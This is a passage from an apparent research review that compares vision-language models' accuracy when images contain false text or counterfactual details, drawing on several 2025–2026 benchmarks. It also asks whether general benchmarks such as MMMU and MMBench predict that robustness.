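| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.94 | 43.80 | 2 | 1 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.03 | 38.95 | 3 | 11 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 58.36 | 36.47 | 4 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.16 | 40.18 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.73 | 36.95 | 6 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.73 | 35.29 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.49 | 36.90 | 8 | 5 |
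| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.39 | 34.66 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.06 | 34.47 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.01 | 28.07 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.78 | 25.49 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.66 | 27.92 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.25 | 25.90 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.88 | 29.03 | 14 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 38.15 | 17.89 | 16 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.37 | 20.35 | 17 | 14 |
| Moonshot-128K-Vision | 28.82 | 14.28 | 18 | 18 |
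| Moonshot-32K-Vision | 28.79 | 14.08 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.54 | 12.77 | 20 | 20 |

The rank correlation between the clean and conflict scores is about 0.96 (1 − (6 × 50.5)/7,980, where 50.5 is the sum of the squared rank differences). The two scores put 177 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order. For capability and robustness, the squared differences add up to 434, so the correlation is about 0.67, and 144 pairs are in the same order. Li and colleagues report neither correlation, but both can be calculated from their published scores.

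A model with a much higher clean score usually stays ahead when the text conflicts with the image, even if it loses more points, because clean scores vary more than the share of them that models keep. The best clean score is 2.3 times the worst, while the share kept ranges from 46% to 75%. Seed-2.0-Pro loses 22 points to conflicting text and Qwen3-VL-30B loses only 10, but Seed-2.0-Pro still finishes 10 points higher.

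Given these spreads, the arithmetic link between clean and conflict accuracy would by itself produce a correlation of nearly 0.9. The correlation of 0.67 is better evidence that models that are good at locating ordinary photographs also resist false text. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.87, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 20 models come from only seven developers. The correlation between capability and robustness is also weaker among the ten most capable models, at 0.25, than among the other ten, at 0.66.

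Several models are exceptions. Qwen3-VL-30B ranks 14th in capability but 4th in robustness, while Seed-2.0-Pro ranks 3rd in capability but 11th in robustness. The developer seems to matter, since Google's four models all rank in the top five for robustness.

The two sizes of Qwen3-VL provide the strongest evidence for the reading-skill argument. The 235-billion-parameter model scores higher than the 30-billion-parameter model on the original photographs (42.78 to 38.88) but lower when the text in them is false (25.49 to 29.03). With the text removed, their scores are almost equal (34.52 to 34.22), so the larger model's advantage on the original photographs comes almost entirely from the text.

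Models that notice more conflicts between text and scene do not necessarily resist the false text better. Li and colleagues also asked two models to report whether the text and the scene agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 14.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini 32.8%, although Gemini's location score was far higher (38.3 versus 15.1). A prompt designed to make the models aware of conflicts raised Gemini's detection rate to 49.0% but lowered its location score slightly, to 37.3. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell to 19.3% and its location score rose to 18.7.

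### Geolocation is not MMMU

The 0.96 correlation is between two versions of the same test. It doesn't show that MMMU would predict the conflict scores equally well, because locating a photograph depends heavily on knowledge of particular places. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro led overall across the four photo collections, but its clean score on Chinese street views was 44.4, compared with 54.7 for Seed-2.0-Pro and 51.5 for Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese developers.

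GPT-5.4's clean score is another reason for doubt, because it is 7 points below that of GPT-4o, a much older model, and 15 points below GPT-5's. A test of college-level knowledge and reasoning is unlikely to rank them in that order. A direct check would run all 20 models on MMMU-Pro with the same settings and compare the results with their conflict and robustness scores. Li and colleagues tested only geolocation and a few related tasks.

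### False text over video

The two Qwen models rank in the opposite order in another test from the same year. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about video clips with text displayed over every frame. In one example, someone fastens wooden beams while the text describes a person cutting metal. The benchmark has 6,057 samples, including clips with contradictory text, accurate text and no added text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the misleading text, and people checked the annotations.

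The table gives accuracy with contradictory text for clips from three existing video datasets. Guessing would yield 25%.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |

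Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by a wide margin. It also has the highest conflict score in geolocation, but there it leads Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.6 points. Qwen3-VL-235B now beats the 30-billion-parameter model on all three sets. Size may help more here because the questions are about actions and the order of events, which a larger model may understand better regardless of the text. The main results don't include each model's accuracy on clips without text, so it's unclear how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead would exist without it.

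On TemporalBench, the two smallest models score well below chance, which means the text drew them towards a wrong option. Qi and colleagues improved Qwen3-VL-8B by training extra modules while leaving its original weights unchanged. Its accuracy with contradictory text rose from 27.8% to 77.1% on LLaVA-Video, which also supplied the training clips, but only from 28.4% to 42.6% on VideoMME. Resistance to contradictory text can therefore change a great deal without a new underlying model, although part of the improvement may be specific to the training material.

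### Handwritten notes beside objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of real objects next to handwritten sticky notes, such as a clock beside the word "taxi", whereas the edited street signs and video overlays are digital. The dataset has 1,162 photographs, each with a clean copy in which a patch of the note's colour hides the word. Models choose between the object and the written word, so every wrong answer follows the text, and guessing would be right half the time.

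The paper's best-known result is an average fall of 26 points across 99 CLIP-type models, which measure how well a label fits a picture but don't write answers. They are relevant because many vision-language models use one as their visual component. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 12 vision-language models, which fell by an average of 27 points.

All 12 models scored between 97.2% and 99.5% when the words in the image were hidden, but their scores ranged from 39.5% for LLaVA-Llama3-8B to 96.8% for GPT-4o when the words were visible. The test with hidden words was so easy that its scores barely predicted these differences.

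Among the matching models, training data predicted robustness, but the number of parameters had no noticeable relation to it. One design, ViT-B-16, scored from 68% to 92% on the photographs with notes, depending on which of ten datasets it was trained on. Larger notes misled the models more.

The weaker matching models' results fit the reading-skill argument well. Six small models, trained on relatively little data, scored 88% to 91% with the words hidden and 90% to 91% with the words visible, probably because they had never learned to read the notes. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 did better on the clean photographs, at 99.2%, but fell to 33.9% with the words visible, far below chance.

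Among the vision-language models, a larger language component usually helped. LLaVA-1.6 scored about 58% on the photographs with notes in its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions and 84.9% with 34 billion, although all three use the same visual component. The largest version is also the best of the three at reading text in images, so in this family better reading went with better resistance. But Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters (52.0%) than with 4 billion (58.1%), and Westerhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimura and colleagues in which models that were better at reading text were easier to mislead.

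In one comparison that includes a general benchmark, Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different vision encoder. Tested alone on the photographs with notes, the new encoder had scored 74.8% and the original 33.9%. But the rebuilt model scored lower than the original model on those photographs (45.5% vs. 54.7%) and on MMBench (60.2% vs. 64.3%). MMBench therefore ranked the two models correctly, while the test of the encoders alone did not. This is only one pair of models, and the researchers didn't tune the training for the new encoder.

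### Reading and ignoring text in the same scene

An insurer needs a model to read the odometer and disregard an irrelevant sticker beside it, so ignoring all text would be a poor solution. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, which tests both skills on the same photographs. Each scene has one question about an object and one about the text, and the model answers each question with and without a misleading word added to the picture. The object questions summarised here are multiple-choice, and the reading questions require a written answer.

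| Model | Object, clean | Object, misleading word | Reading, clean | Reading, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

Of the six models, LLaVA-1.5-7B reads text least accurately but is the hardest to mislead about objects. Qwen3-VL-8B reads far more accurately and is almost as hard to mislead, while SmolVLM-2B has middling reading accuracy and is the easiest to mislead. Clean reading accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.37 with accuracy on objects beside a misleading word, but with only six models, this is not evidence of a trend in either direction.

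In training experiments on the same benchmark, Waseda and colleagues first trained copies of the models only on object questions with misleading words. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on these questions rose from 68.3% to 97.6%, but its clean reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Copies trained on both object and reading questions learned when to use the text. LLaVA-1.5-13B then reached 97.0% on object questions and stayed at 53.2% on reading.

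A model can therefore read well without being misled by false text, at least on scenes like those in its training. The two trained copies would also score equally well on a conflict test with questions only about objects, even though one can barely read, which is a weakness of such tests.

A model's ability to choose between reading and ignoring text in an image seems to depend mainly on its language component. Training only the visual component of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its accuracy on objects with misleading words from 65.9% to 62.3%. Training only the language component raised it to 98.5%, the same as training both. This fits the finding that larger language components made LLaVA more resistant to handwritten notes.

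Models can also make the opposite error and misread legible text. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested 11 models on 150 pairs of scenes, with an unusual string printed identically in both scenes of each pair. One scene suited a conventional word, while the other made the string look like an identifier. The scene affected how often models replaced the string with the conventional word. Two models made this replacement more often on a plain grey background than in either scene, at rates of 25.33% and 36.67%. Since that background does not suggest the conventional word, these errors most likely come from the models' language prior.

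## Experiments with images that contradict common knowledge

Experimenters can measure the effect of a language prior by asking a model the same question about a normal picture and an edited copy. For example, if the picture shows a dog and the copy adds a fifth leg, the correct answers to "How many legs does this dog have?" are four and five. A model that relied on its prior would answer four both times.

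Some of HallusionBench's edited images contradict common knowledge, and V-FAT's first level pairs unusual pictures with neutral questions. Clean accuracy is harder to interpret here than in tests with false captions, because a model can answer questions about ordinary pictures correctly without using the images. A high clean score may therefore come from good vision, good memory or both.

### CounterCount

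*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Alshanqiti and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 554 pairs of pictures in 17 categories, including animals, vehicles, landmarks, flags and logos. The edited pictures show things like a three-legged cat or a Japanese flag with three red circles. In the multiple-choice version, the four options include both the number in the picture and the usual number.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones, a retention of 54%. When they were wrong, they mostly gave the usual number. People's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. These figures slightly overstate human accuracy, because each answer is a majority vote of 25 people who had passed a trial with six edited pictures and so knew that unusual numbers might appear. The models had no such preview, but their accuracy rose when they were told that some images were altered and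 that they should count only what they saw.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the counterfactual ones, where Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B 62.1%. Neither of those two models scored above 96.9% on the normal images, so they kept at least 67% and 64% of their accuracy, while Sonnet 5 kept 49%. With 554 images, a gap of 15 to 17 points is far too large to be chance. The paper presents the full results for all 16 models as charts, and three models are too few for a meaningful correlation. Still, choosing the model with the best score on normal images would have meant choosing one that was below average on the counterfactual ones.

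Larger models did not always do better. An earlier version of the dataset, with 168 pairs, gave these multiple-choice results on counterfactual images:

| Model | Correct | Gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.7% | 41.0% |
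| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 40.0% |

Accuracy rose with size in the Qwen3-VL family but not in the Gemma 3 family. The largest Gemma 3 model gave the usual number about twice as often as the smallest, though it made fewer errors of other kinds (21% against 35%). It may have counted more accurately but also had a stronger bias toward the usual number. With only 168 pictures, its lower accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in usual-number answers is too large for that. Gemma-4-31B's good result in the current version suggests that later Gemma models need not have this problem.

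### How a strong prior can reverse a ranking

A simple calculation shows why the best model on normal images can do poorly on edited ones. Suppose that a model answers from its prior on a share p of the items, and on the rest looks at the picture and counts correctly with probability v. The prior is right for every normal image and wrong for every counterfactual one, so

clean accuracy = p + (1 − p)v

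conflict accuracy = (1 − p)v

The difference between the two scores is p, the share of questions a model answers from its prior. For the average of the 16 models, p is 42% and v, the accuracy when a model does count, is 49.5/57.9, or about 85%. For Sonnet 5, p is 49% and v is 94%. On these assumptions, Sonnet 5 is more accurate than the average model when it counts, but it relies on its prior more often.

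Better counting raises a model's scores on both normal and counterfactual images, whereas heavier reliance on its prior raises the normal score and lowers the counterfactual one. For example, a hypothetical model that counts with 85% accuracy and relies on its prior for 30% of the items would score 89.5% on normal images and 59.5% on counterfactual ones. A second model that counts equally well but relies on its prior for 50% of the items would score 92.5% and 42.5%. Across a group of models, the correlation between the two scores would be −1 if the models differed only in reliance on the prior (p) and +1 if they differed only in counting accuracy (v).

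The calculation is crude, because a model may weigh the prior against the image instead of choosing one, and an extra leg can be harder to see than four normal ones. Still, it shows that the sign of the correlation depends on how the models differ, so a result from one group of models may not hold for another.

### Near-total failure in seven domains

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much steeper drop. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 in seven domains: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. All five models scored 100% on a check with unmodified pictures, which covered every domain except the grids. Average counting accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%.

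The models were right about birds with a third leg 1.01% of the time and about mammals with a fifth leg 2.50% of the time. They were right about altered car logos 0.44% of the time and about altered shoe logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, 17.57% of the time. Across all domains, 75.70% of answers were mistakes the researchers had predicted. On the optical illusions, the models did no better than chance, because they tended to give the famous answer even when the researchers had redrawn the image so that this answer was wrong.

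These results provide little evidence about ranking. The five models had identical clean scores, so those scores can't rank them, and the best conflict score, 20.25% for o4-mini, was only about three points above the average. All five models had much the same weakness, so a general benchmark could have ranked them correctly on other visual tasks without revealing it.

CounterCount's average may be so much higher because its models are newer and its multiple-choice questions include the right answer. Alzahrani and colleagues also point out that the older test includes some high counts, which are hard for reasons unrelated to the prior. A model may answer from memory that an ordinary American flag has 50 stars, so a perfect score on unmodified flags doesn't show that it could count 49 or 51.

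In the patterned grids, the number of dots or marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, and one cell breaks it. The researchers invented these grids, so the models could not have memorised them, yet the models often answered as if the odd cell followed the pattern. Some of what looks like a language prior may therefore be a tendency to fill in details from the rest of the picture.

### ContraSense

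CounterCount and the seven-domain test mostly require counting. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, cover a wider range with ContraSense, a set of 4,698 questions about computer-generated pictures, including a black banana, a cat towering over a city and a burning ice cube. The questions ask about the objects, their colours and number, how they relate to each other, and what is odd about the scene. A comparison set has normal pictures made in the same way and nearly the same types of question.

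The fourth column of figures below covers a smaller set of questions whose answers directly contradict common expectations. The researchers selected these by hand because many of the other questions about odd pictures have ordinary answers.

| Model | Normal images | ContraSense | Retention | Directly contradictory questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.95 | 54.02 | 59% | 39.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.08 | 60.03 | 70% | 45.01 |
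| GPT-4o | 85.44 | 52.11 | 61% | 40.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.44 | 51.98 | 61% | 43.18 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 81.74 | 37.55 | 46% | 31.79 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 80.97 | 35.89 | 44% | 32.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.72 | 47.13 | 58% | 39.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.18 | 36.91 | 47% | 32.77 |

People scored 96.04% on ContraSense. The rank correlation between the models' normal and ContraSense scores, calculated from these figures, is 0.85, with a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.98. The normal score has a correlation of 0.66 with retention and 0.57 with accuracy on the directly contradictory questions. Eight models are too few to show that these three correlations differ, but their order is what we would expect if the ordinary questions in ContraSense raise its correlation with the normal score.

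This test gives some support to the idea that models that are better in general also handle conflict better. Comparing ContraSense with MMMU or MMBench might give less support, because the normal questions match ContraSense more closely in format and subject. The commonsense questions, one type of normal question, hardly require vision. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still answered these questions with an average accuracy of over 95%.

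Gemini 2.0 Flash is the clearest exception. Its normal score is close to those of DeepSeek-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, but it beats both by about 10 points on ContraSense. The scoring may account for some of the differences between models. The researchers counted an answer as option A if their program couldn't find a letter in it, and most of the models chose the last option, E, too rarely.

### Why colour can be easier than counting

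Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, found almost no drop when they changed the colour of familiar objects. They asked three models with about 7 billion parameters what colour "this" strawberry was, and did the same for hundreds of other objects. All three were right more than 80% of the time even when the colour was wrong for the object:

| Model | "This" object, usual colour | "This" object, changed colour | "Most" such objects, changed colour |
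|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.09 | 81.74 | 37.91 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.22 | 83.65 | 47.48 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.78 | 82.61 | 43.30 |

Retention for "this" object was between 95% and nearly 100%. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements about similar shades, such as gold and orange. The last column shows the opposite failure, in which the picture had too much influence on answers about general knowledge. With a blue strawberry in the picture, the models often got the colour of most strawberries wrong, although they usually got it right when the picture showed a red one. A conflict test that scores every answer by what the image shows would miss this problem.

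The design of the pictures helps explain why colour was so easy. Golovanevsky and colleagues placed each object on a white background and recoloured all of it. An extra leg occupies only a small part of the picture, and the model has to find the legs, tell them apart and count them. The training data may also matter. People often mention the colour of a car or a shirt because it varies, but few captions give the number of legs on a dog, so models get much less practice at counting legs in pictures.

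The white background may be just as important. When Vo and colleagues masked the background of their altered pictures, counting accuracy nearly doubled, rising by 21.09 percentage points. Models are apparently more likely to give the usual answer when a chicken is shown in a farmyard than when it is shown on its own. Even so, accuracy stayed far below the 80% that the smaller models reached on colour, so the background explains only part of the difference.

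ContraSense shows that colour questions aren't always easy. On its directly contradictory questions, the eight models identified colours correctly only 27% to 46% of the time. They averaged 33% on colour and 42% on number, which suggests that counting isn't always harder, although there were only about 100 colour questions and 48 number questions. The low colour scores also suggest that a full scene with two objects and five answer options is much harder than one recoloured object on a blank page. A developer could therefore report near-perfect or very poor resistance to counterfactual colours, depending on which pictures it used.

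### Failing to see and failing to use

A model that answers that a five-legged dog in an image has four legs may have missed the extra leg, or it may have detected it and still relied on prior knowledge that dogs have four. Both failures produce the same answer, so researchers have tried to distinguish them by examining the model's internal state.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using recoloured and resized objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*. For each object, they measured how much the model's internal state differed between the altered and normal versions, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, at a processing layer before the answer was settled. The difference was about as large when the model went on to favour "yellow" as when it favoured "blue", with ratios between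 the two cases ranging from 0.81 to 1.20.

They also trained simple classifiers to read the colour from the model's internal state. These scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and above 0.99 by the middle (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifiers were about equally confident whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. The colour information was therefore nearly always present, and the failures arose later in processing.

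The paper's best-known numbers are less convincing than this comparison. Across seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.198 with the strength of the colour signal inside the model, and 0.847 with the final margin between the image's answer and the prior's answer. But the researchers counted a case as a success if that margin was positive, so a high correlation between the success rate and the margin is almost automatic. The 0.198 is also hard to interpret, because different models' internal signals don't share a common scale.

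The researchers then replaced the model's internal state for the blue banana with its state for the yellow banana partway through the computation. This changed 60% to 84% of outcomes from the answer supported by the image to the one supported by prior knowledge. Replacing only the parts of the state that correspond to the image had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text parts had almost none. The experiment confirms that the answer depends on the visual information at that stage, but it doesn't explain why models sometimes answer from prior knowledge despite having that information.

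*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking models direct questions. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach and men are playing volleyball. The model must complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and may choose volleyball because the words suggest it. In cases like this, four models confirmed that soccer was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time, but correctly denied that the women were playing volleyball only 16% to 30% of the time.

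The models may see the evidence without using it, but a tendency to say "yes" is a simpler explanation that also fits, because the right answer is "yes" for the questions about soccer and "no" for the question about volleyball. The models also recognised the evidence more often when they completed the sentence correctly, by about 10 points on average, which suggests that vision plays some part in the failures.

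For counting, the evidence is more mixed. In Alzahrani and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention (weight in its calculations) to the edited part of the picture when it answered correctly than when it didn't. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 19.6%. Artificially increasing that weight raised average accuracy on counterfactual images by 3.3 points across 14 models. This added no new information, so the models must already have had some of what they needed. But the gain is small compared with a drop of 42 points, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

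The masking result also suggests that models fail to use what they see, because removing a background adds no information about a chicken's legs. But it may make the legs easier to pick out. On some of Vo and colleagues' questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then declined. The decline may mean that long reasoning lowers accuracy, or that models reason longest about the questions they find hardest.

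### What the two failures imply for general scores

If models fail because they don't see the extra leg, better vision should fix the problem. Benchmarks that test careful reading of charts, diagrams and small objects would then predict accuracy on counterfactual images reasonably well. In the calculation above, better vision would raise v, which would raise both scores.

If models see the leg but answer from the prior, general benchmarks provide little information about that tendency. The image agrees with common knowledge in most of their questions, so relying heavily on the prior barely lowers a model's score and may even raise it. Two models could have the same MMMU score and very different values of p. Knowledge that raises the MMMU score might also strengthen the expectations that cause errors on edited pictures, which would fit the pattern in the Gemma 3 family.

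The colour experiments allow a rough check of whether MMBench scores predict performance when image and prior knowledge conflict. InternVL2-8B answered 82.3% of ordinary MMBench questions correctly in the tests by Miyai and colleagues, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.3% in the study of handwritten notes. The settings may differ, but the gap is large. The order reversed on the recoloured objects, where LLaVA-1.5 favoured the answer shown in the image over the one from prior knowledge in 91% of cases and InternVL2 in only 58%.

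That reversal depends partly on how success is measured. The 91% and 58% come from comparing the internal scores of two candidate words. In a later experiment on 293 of the same objects, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report accuracies of 86.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 83.6% for InternVL2. The weaker model's advantage nearly disappears, though MMBench scores still fail to predict the result.

Comparisons within model families are more encouraging, since the larger model gave the image's answer at least as often as the smaller one. InternVL2 did so in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL in 75% with 7 billion and 96% with 72 billion. LLaVA-1.5 remained at 91% across its two sizes. Failures to use visual information can therefore become rarer as models grow. A general benchmark score that rises with model size would then predict this improvement, even if the benchmark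 did not test how models handle the conflict.

None of these counting experiments fully separates vision from reliance on the prior, because models can answer questions about the normal pictures from memory. A third type of picture would help, such as an invented creature with five legs, for which models have no familiar number to recall. Accuracy on such pictures would estimate v directly. Researchers could then check whether general benchmark scores predict how well models count, how often they ignore what they have counted, or both.

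## What general benchmarks measure when the image is removed

A model can correctly answer a question about an ordinary dog's legs without using the picture, and general benchmarks also contain questions that can be answered without the image. To measure how much this affects scores, researchers remove the image, replace it with an unrelated one or damage it, and ask the same questions again. The part of the score that remains can't be evidence that the model uses the images, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores them either, because a model may use an image it doesn't need.

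Guessing needs to be subtracted first. If a model scores s with the images and t without them, and guessing would yield c, then

surviving share = (t − c) / (s − c)

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 54.85% on a sample of MMMU questions with the images and 46.09% without them. Guessing would have scored 26.04%, so GPT-4o kept about 70% of its margin over chance without the images.

### Removing the image from MMMU

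The GPT-4o figures come from *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine vision-language models with eight language models that received only the text. GPT-4o scored highest in both groups. The paper gives the ratio of GPT-4o's score with images to its score without them as 1.1, though it is closer to 1.2. Without images, GPT-4o still scored higher on MMMU than five of the nine models that had them, including GPT-4V.

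The researchers judged the image unnecessary in only 2.97% of MMMU questions, compared with 43.08% in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They suggest that language models answering without the image also benefit from leaked questions and from educated guesses based on the answer options.

The MMEvalPro benchmark adds two questions to each original question, one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge needed. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. In one geometry problem, GPT-4o gave the right answer about an angle but couldn't correctly count the triangles in the figure. Under this rule, GPT-4o scored 25.08% on MMMU with images and 8.71% without them, which makes the effect of removing the images much clearer.

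However, the nine vision-language models ranked in nearly the same order under the stricter rule as they did by ordinary MMMU accuracy. The rank correlation, calculated from the published results, is 0.90. A benchmark can greatly overstate how well models see and still rank them much as a better test would.

Other researchers tried to remove the faulty questions. As Huang and colleagues describe it, MMStar (2024) filters out questions from existing benchmarks that don't rely on the image. The changes that turned MMMU into MMMU-Pro had the same aim and lowered every tested model's score, but newer models can still answer many of the remaining questions blind. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three models on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, where guessing yields 25%:

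| Model | With images | Without images | Image adds | Filtered questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 68.2% |

Without images, the three models rank in the opposite order, so the ability to answer without the image can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro leads when images are included. Its lower score without images may even be a good sign, if it more often responded that the image was missing.

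For the last column, the researchers removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 428 of 1,730 questions, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the ranking. The swap is weak evidence that the original ranking was wrong, because the new gap of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard error of either score, about 2.3 points. The filter also removes too much. It removed 75% of the questions, but three models guessing independently would have removed 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, even if no question were answerable from the text.

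The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 did better on 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects when the researchers left out the image without saying so than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Audits that use the guessing prompt may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

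### Shuffling images and questions

Removing the image shows how far the text alone can take a model, but not how far the image alone can. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, measured both on 23 benchmarks by shuffling the inputs. They tested each benchmark under four conditions:

- the original image and question
- the original question with a random image
- the original image with a random question
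- a random image and a random question

The answer options stay the same throughout. The last condition is the baseline, and the gains over it in the second and third conditions show what the text and the image contribute separately. The researchers used random images instead of blank ones because models can react unpredictably to inputs unlike anything in their training. To reduce the influence of any single model, they took the majority vote of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

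The question alone raised accuracy 11.35 points above the baseline on MMMU, and the image alone raised it by 41 points on MMBench. In the earlier example with the apples, one can almost infer the question from the picture and the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only four of the 23 benchmarks, including POPE and MME, clearly required both inputs.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that designers who tried to remove text-only shortcuts from benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro and MMStar often created image-only ones. The finding also held for newer models. Qwen models scored about ten percent higher on MMBench than an older model of similar size, but their image-only scores also rose significantly.

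A false caption can mislead a model that answers from the text, but it would not affect one that answers from the image and the options. MMBench's image-only shortcut is therefore no reason to expect the benchmark to predict resistance to false captions poorly. The shortcut does raise doubt about whether a high MMBench score shows careful reading of the question, which matters when a question is about one small part of a document.

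### How much the image adds on MMBench and MMMU-Pro

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on samples of 869 MMBench questions and 532 ten-option MMMU-Pro questions. It defines a model's visual gain as its score with the image minus its score without it. In this table, the first three rows are averages over the nine models, and the last two are calculated from the published scores.

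| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy without images | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| Visual gain | 46.7 | 11.9 |
| Visual gain as a share of the average score | 53% | 33% |
| Visual gain as a share of the differences between models | 91% | 65% |

The last row is the covariance of visual gain with the total score, divided by the variance of the total score. It matters more for prediction than the row above it. If every model scored 24% without images, those points would raise every total equally and leave the ranking unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, the image accounts for a third of the average score but about two-thirds of the variance between models. Random error in the scores with images inflates the second figure, but it would probably stay above half without that error.

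MMMU-Pro therefore ranks these models largely by how much they gain from the images, even though most of their points don't depend on them. This result may not hold for larger models. The three models in *Mirage* gained 18 to 36 points from the images, compared with 7 to 17 here, even though they had only four options to choose from.

The two benchmarks also rank the nine models very differently. The rank correlation between their scores is only about 0.15, and InternVL3.5-14B comes first on MMMU-Pro but seventh on MMBench. Chance could explain much of this, since the MMBench scores span only 5.4 points. But two general benchmarks that rank similar models this differently can't both be good predictors of how those models handle conflict between image and text.

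The same study damaged the images in 133 ways. Inverting the colours lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Images add less to accuracy on MMMU-Pro, so the smaller drop does not show that models are more robust there. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the visual gain. By that measure, the harshest resampling of the image removed 65.6% of its benefit on MMBench and 72.9% on MMMU-Pro.

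### Hallucination tests with part of the picture missing

POPE's questions cannot be answered reliably without the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with no image. Six scored 50% or 51% on POPE, which is what guessing yields, and Gemma 3 12B scored 57%. But when the researchers randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens, the units in which a model's visual component passes on a picture, accuracy fell by only about 3% for two of the models.

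That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the visual component had already mixed information from different parts of the picture before the researchers deleted the tokens. The remaining tokens could still contain information about the deleted ones. When the researchers instead blacked out 75% of the picture, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 76–81%, a substantial loss but still far better than guessing. High POPE scores seem to depend more on a rough impression of the scene than on a close look at the object in question.

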